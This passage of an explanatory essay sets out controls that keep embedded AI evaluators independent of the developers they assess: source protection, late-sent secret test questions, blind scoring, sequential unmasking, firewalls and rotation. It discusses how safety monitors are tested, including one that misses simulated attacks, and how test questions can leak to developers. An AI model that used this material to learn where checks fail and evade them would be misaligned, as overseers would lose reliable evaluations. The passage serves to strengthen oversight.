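A log that names every interviewee could deter employees from talking or help a company find out who revealed a problem. The evaluator can replace each name with a code number and keep the key outside the company. The developer's copy can give only the week of each interview, since a manager could match an exact time with room bookings or door records.

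Replacing names with codes does little to protect sources in a small team. If only three engineers maintain a monitor, a report that cites "an engineer responsible for the monitor" almost identifies its source. The evaluator could interview all three for the same length of time, using the same questions. Their manager would then know that each had spoken to the evaluator, but not which of them had admitted a problem.

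Evaluators shouldn't promise complete secrecy, because a court may order them to hand over records. Charnock and colleagues cite a federal court's order that the bank Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. The evaluator should explain this risk before an interview and record only the personal details that a later check would require.

The employee may also need the record for her own protection. The evaluator could give her a dated receipt listing the topics she discussed and any documents she shared. If her employer later accused her of revealing something else, she could ask the evaluator to release the matching entry to a neutral reviewer. The receipt would only help if the entry was detailed enough to answer the accusation, so the evaluator has to weigh the need for detail against the risk of exposing her.

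### Keeping questions from the developer

Evaluators can keep test questions secret from the developer by restricting who sees them and delaying their use. If the questions must pass through the developer's servers, the evaluator can practise on other questions and send the test questions only at the end, to a version of the model the developer can no longer change.

An evaluator could also mix 200 real questions with 800 decoys, making it harder for someone reading the server log to tell which subjects the test covers. But this would require five times as many queries, and a developer that trained on all 1,000 questions would still train on the real ones.

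People also reveal confidential information in conversation. METR warns its staff about meeting titles on room displays, poor soundproofing, and confirming that they don't have access to something, which reveals information by exclusion. That last mistake could also expose a test. If an evaluator tells an engineer that the questions don't cover viruses, and later that they don't cover toxins, she can soon guess what they do cover.

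METR has new staff practise their replies in mock questioning, and keeps a log of slips and near-misses. It designed these measures to protect confidential information, including developers' secrets, but evaluators could use the same training to avoid revealing their test questions. Such training works only if people report small mistakes. An evaluator who expects punishment for an accidental hint will be tempted not to report it, and then nobody will know to replace the question.

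### Hiding the model from the scorers

Someone outside the scoring team can hide a model's identity from the scorers by removing the names, mixing in answers from other models, and shuffling them all. METR refers to unreleased models by animal codenames such as "playful-panda". The codenames limit what its other staff learn, but they don't blind scorers who already know which company's model they are testing.

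Scorers may recognise a model's style even when the model's name is hidden, but the evaluator can test for this by asking them to guess the sources after they submit their marks. Suppose the answers come in equal numbers from three models, and the scorers guess the source of 90. They would get about 30 right by chance. If they got 50 right, the blinding would have failed, although their marks might still be fair.

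Blind scoring would do little to protect an assessment of a company's monitoring system, because the evaluator knows whose system it is. In that case, it is more useful to control when the evaluator hears the company's explanation.

### What forensic scientists learned about timing

Forensic scientists face a similar problem. A fingerprint examiner may know that a suspect has confessed, or that a senior colleague has already declared a match. This information could be relevant to a jury, but it shouldn't affect the examiner's judgment of whether two prints look alike.

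Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron tested this in a 2006 experiment with five experienced fingerprint examiners. Each unknowingly re-examined a pair of prints that he or she had judged to match about five years earlier. A colleague said the prints came from a notorious case in which the FBI had wrongly linked an American lawyer to the 2004 Madrid train bombings, but asked the examiner to ignore this and judge only the prints. Three examiners now said the prints didn't match, a fourth said there wasn't enough information to decide, and only one repeated the original verdict.

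The experiment had only five participants and no comparison group, and examiners sometimes change their minds for no obvious reason. In a larger test that Bradford Ulery and colleagues published in 2012, examiners repeated about nine in ten of their earlier matches after several months. If each of the five had a 10% chance of changing a verdict anyway, four or more would do so about once in 2,000 experiments. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but the story about the FBI was a much stronger hint than most examiners hear at work.

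Dror and Greg Hampikian found a similar pattern with DNA in 2011. They gave 17 analysts the evidence from a real rape case but not the background. The original analysts, who knew more about the case, had concluded that the suspect could not be excluded as a source of the DNA. Only one of the new analysts agreed, while twelve excluded him and four called the evidence inconclusive. Background knowledge may explain the difference, but the new analysts also worked in a different laboratory and may have interpreted mixed samples by stricter rules.

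Dan Krane and colleagues proposed sequential unmasking in 2008 to counter this kind of bias in DNA analysis. The analyst interprets the crime scene sample and writes down the result before seeing the suspect's DNA profile, so he can't decide that a faint mark is meaningful because it fits the suspect. Later versions let examiners revise their first analysis, as long as they keep the original and record the reason for the change.

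An embedded evaluator could also record a provisional verdict before meeting the developers. Suppose he finds in the logs that a safety monitor missed 12 of 100 simulated attacks. He writes down how serious the misses are and what would change his mind, then meets the team that built the monitor. The engineers explain that four of the missed attacks used a tool that no agent in the company can reach. If he confirms this, he revises the figure to eight misses out of 96 and keeps both verdicts. A reviewer can then see how the verdict changed after the meeting and judge whether the engineers' facts or their confidence persuaded him.

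Sequential unmasking lets evaluators learn from staff without giving up their independent first impression. It is probably the best control for embedded assessments, where a complete ban on contact would remove most of the evidence. But neither of Dror's experiments tested the method itself, and nobody seems to have tested it on AI evaluators.

The method also depends on someone deciding which background facts the evaluator needs at the start. METR's staff couldn't have found some of the weaknesses at Anthropic without specific knowledge of its systems, so an evaluator may need an engineer to explain how a monitor works before testing it. That engineer could easily go on to explain why the monitor is good enough. The evaluator can ask for technical descriptions first and opinions later, but the two often come together in conversation.

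### Firewalls

A firewall can separate the people who talk to the developer from the people who hold the test questions. METR uses one for its team at Anthropic. The French technology site Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects have no access to that team's work.

Clubic describes a one-way restriction that keeps the embedded team's information from METR's other researchers. This should reduce leaks of Anthropic's secrets, and it makes a METR researcher on a friendlier project less likely to mention an unfinished finding to Anthropic. To keep test questions secret, an evaluator would also have to stop its embedded staff from seeing them, and Clubic doesn't mention any such restriction.

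METR's general rules for unreleased models are stricter about test material. Only the researchers involved in an evaluation can generate or see the model's answers, and METR makes a secret copy of its code for each evaluation. But these rules could prevent a useful review, because a colleague who can't see the answers can't tell whether the team scored them fairly. A good firewall therefore needs an exception for a named reviewer.

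Firewalls often fail because an organisation is too small to give the embedded team and the testers different managers. A shared manager may pass on a hint without noticing. A firewall also can't remove an interest that the whole organisation shares, as GAO recognised in government contracting. Clubic reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture directly for the first phase of its evaluation work. Even if Accenture separated all its teams, they would still work for a company that Anthropic pays.

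### Changing the people and asking outsiders to check

Rotating evaluators limits the time each one has to form friendships with a developer's staff. Charnock and colleagues note that bank supervisors, nuclear regulators and auditors use rotation or waiting periods to protect independence. They warn that each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems, and that there may not be enough qualified people to rotate.

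If a team has six places and each person stays for a year, the evaluator can replace one person every two months and always have experienced people on site. If each newcomer needs a month to become useful, the team loses about 8% of its working time. The team would lose the same amount of time if the evaluator replaced all six at once, but nobody on site would know the systems.

A weakness of gradual replacement is that newcomers learn from the evaluators they are meant to balance. A departing evaluator may tell his successor that one team is trustworthy and another is difficult. To reduce this effect, the newcomer could reassess one old finding from the evidence before reading the earlier verdict or hearing about the teams.

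Companies reportedly want to stop evaluators from working at two developers at once. This would reduce the risk that someone will carry secrets to a competitor, but an evaluator who has seen only one company's monitoring may come to think that its weaknesses are normal. Moving evaluators between companies after a waiting period would let them compare the companies' monitoring, but developers are nervous about evaluators having that knowledge.

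Charnock et al. suggest periodic review by colleagues who don't work inside the developer, especially where rotation isn't possible. These reviewers haven't spent months in informal contact with the engineers, so they may question an explanation the embedded team no longer notices. They should see the evidence for a finding before they read its conclusion, for the same reason that a forensic examiner should see the crime-scene sample first.

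Rules against taking documents offsite can keep reviewers from checking an embedded team's evidence, because offsite reviewers may receive only the team's finished write-up. They need to read the evidence on the developer's machines, either in person or through remote access. It also helps if they choose some log entries at random. If the embedded team picks all the evidence, reviewers can check its reasoning but won't discover what it overlooked.

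### The controls compared

| Control | What it protects | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company laptops and screened notes | Mostly the developer's secrets | Delay, less privacy for evaluators | The developer learns the evaluator's plans |
| Developer observer | Live systems and settings | Staff time | Employees give official answers |
| Two evaluators in each interview | Against evaluator influence | Twice the interview time | Both develop the same loyalties |
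| Neutral observer | Against influence, leakage and tampering at the events watched | Clearance, training and pay | Misses most informal contact |
| Contact log | Evidence of contact and changes | A few minutes a day, secure storage | People leave things out |
| Secret questions, sent late | Against test leakage | New questions for each test | Hints, or reuse after servers have logged them |
| Blind scoring | Against biased marks | Extra answers to mark | Scorers recognise the model |
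| Sequential unmasking | Against influence on judgments | More writing, slower interviews | Opinions arrive with the technical explanation |
| Firewall | Against leakage between teams | Colleagues can't help or review | A shared manager or a shared interest |
| Rotation | Against familiarity | Training new people | Newcomers inherit old views |
| Review by non-embedded colleagues | Against influence on conclusions | Travel and access | They see only selected evidence |

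### Six evaluators and a secret test

Suppose an evaluator sends a six-person team to a developer for four months. The evaluator has to judge the company's safety monitors and use 200 secret questions to test whether a new model can help an amateur with dangerous laboratory work.

Two of the six people should run the test from their own office and never enter the developer's. The other four can work on site without access to the questions, since anyone who knew the questions could reveal them at lunch. Before the visit starts, the evaluator deposits hashes of the questions and scoring rules with a third party.

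The two testers still need advice on getting the best performance from the model. The developer's engineers can give this advice in writing, and the testers can try it on 150 of the questions. They should treat those questions as exposed from then on, because the company's servers may have logged them. They keep the other 50 for the final score and send them once, after the developer has frozen the model. With only 50 questions, that score has a standard error of up to seven percentage points, so a result close to the level of concern would require more questions.

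The testers remove the model's name from its answers and mix in answers from two older models. Two colleagues who have never met anyone from the developer then mark all the answers. The developer gets no interim scores, and its engineers can comment on the scoring rules only after the marking is finished.

On site, the other four evaluators conduct interviews in pairs. If they hold ten one-hour interviews a week, the second interviewer adds ten hours, or about 6% of their combined 160-hour week. They write a provisional verdict on each monitor before hearing its builders defend it. A company observer can attend when the evaluators change live settings, but not when they interview staff.

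Once a month, a colleague from the evaluator's head office spends two days with the team. She picks 20 log entries at random, checks them against the company's calendar, and reads the evidence for one finding before seeing its verdict. Rotating team members would make little sense during the team's short stay, since a newcomer might spend a quarter of it learning the systems. If the developer invited the team back for another four months, the evaluator could replace two of the four members.

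Suppose an engineer complains to an embedded evaluator over lunch that biology tests always make her model look more dangerous than it is. The evaluator can't leak the test questions, because he has never seen them, and he can't influence the marks if he stays away from the markers. But he may become more sympathetic to the company when he judges its monitors. The log will include the conversation only if he writes it down, and the monthly reviewer will probably miss its effect unless his verdict is hard to reconcile with the evidence.

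These precautions also don't stop the developer from offering only its most loyal engineers for interview. The team can record whom it asked to interview and whom the developer refused, and report any refusal that affects a finding. The evaluator's director may be the weakest point of the firewall, because she supervises both groups and negotiates the next visit. Someone who has no part in those negotiations should approve the conclusions.
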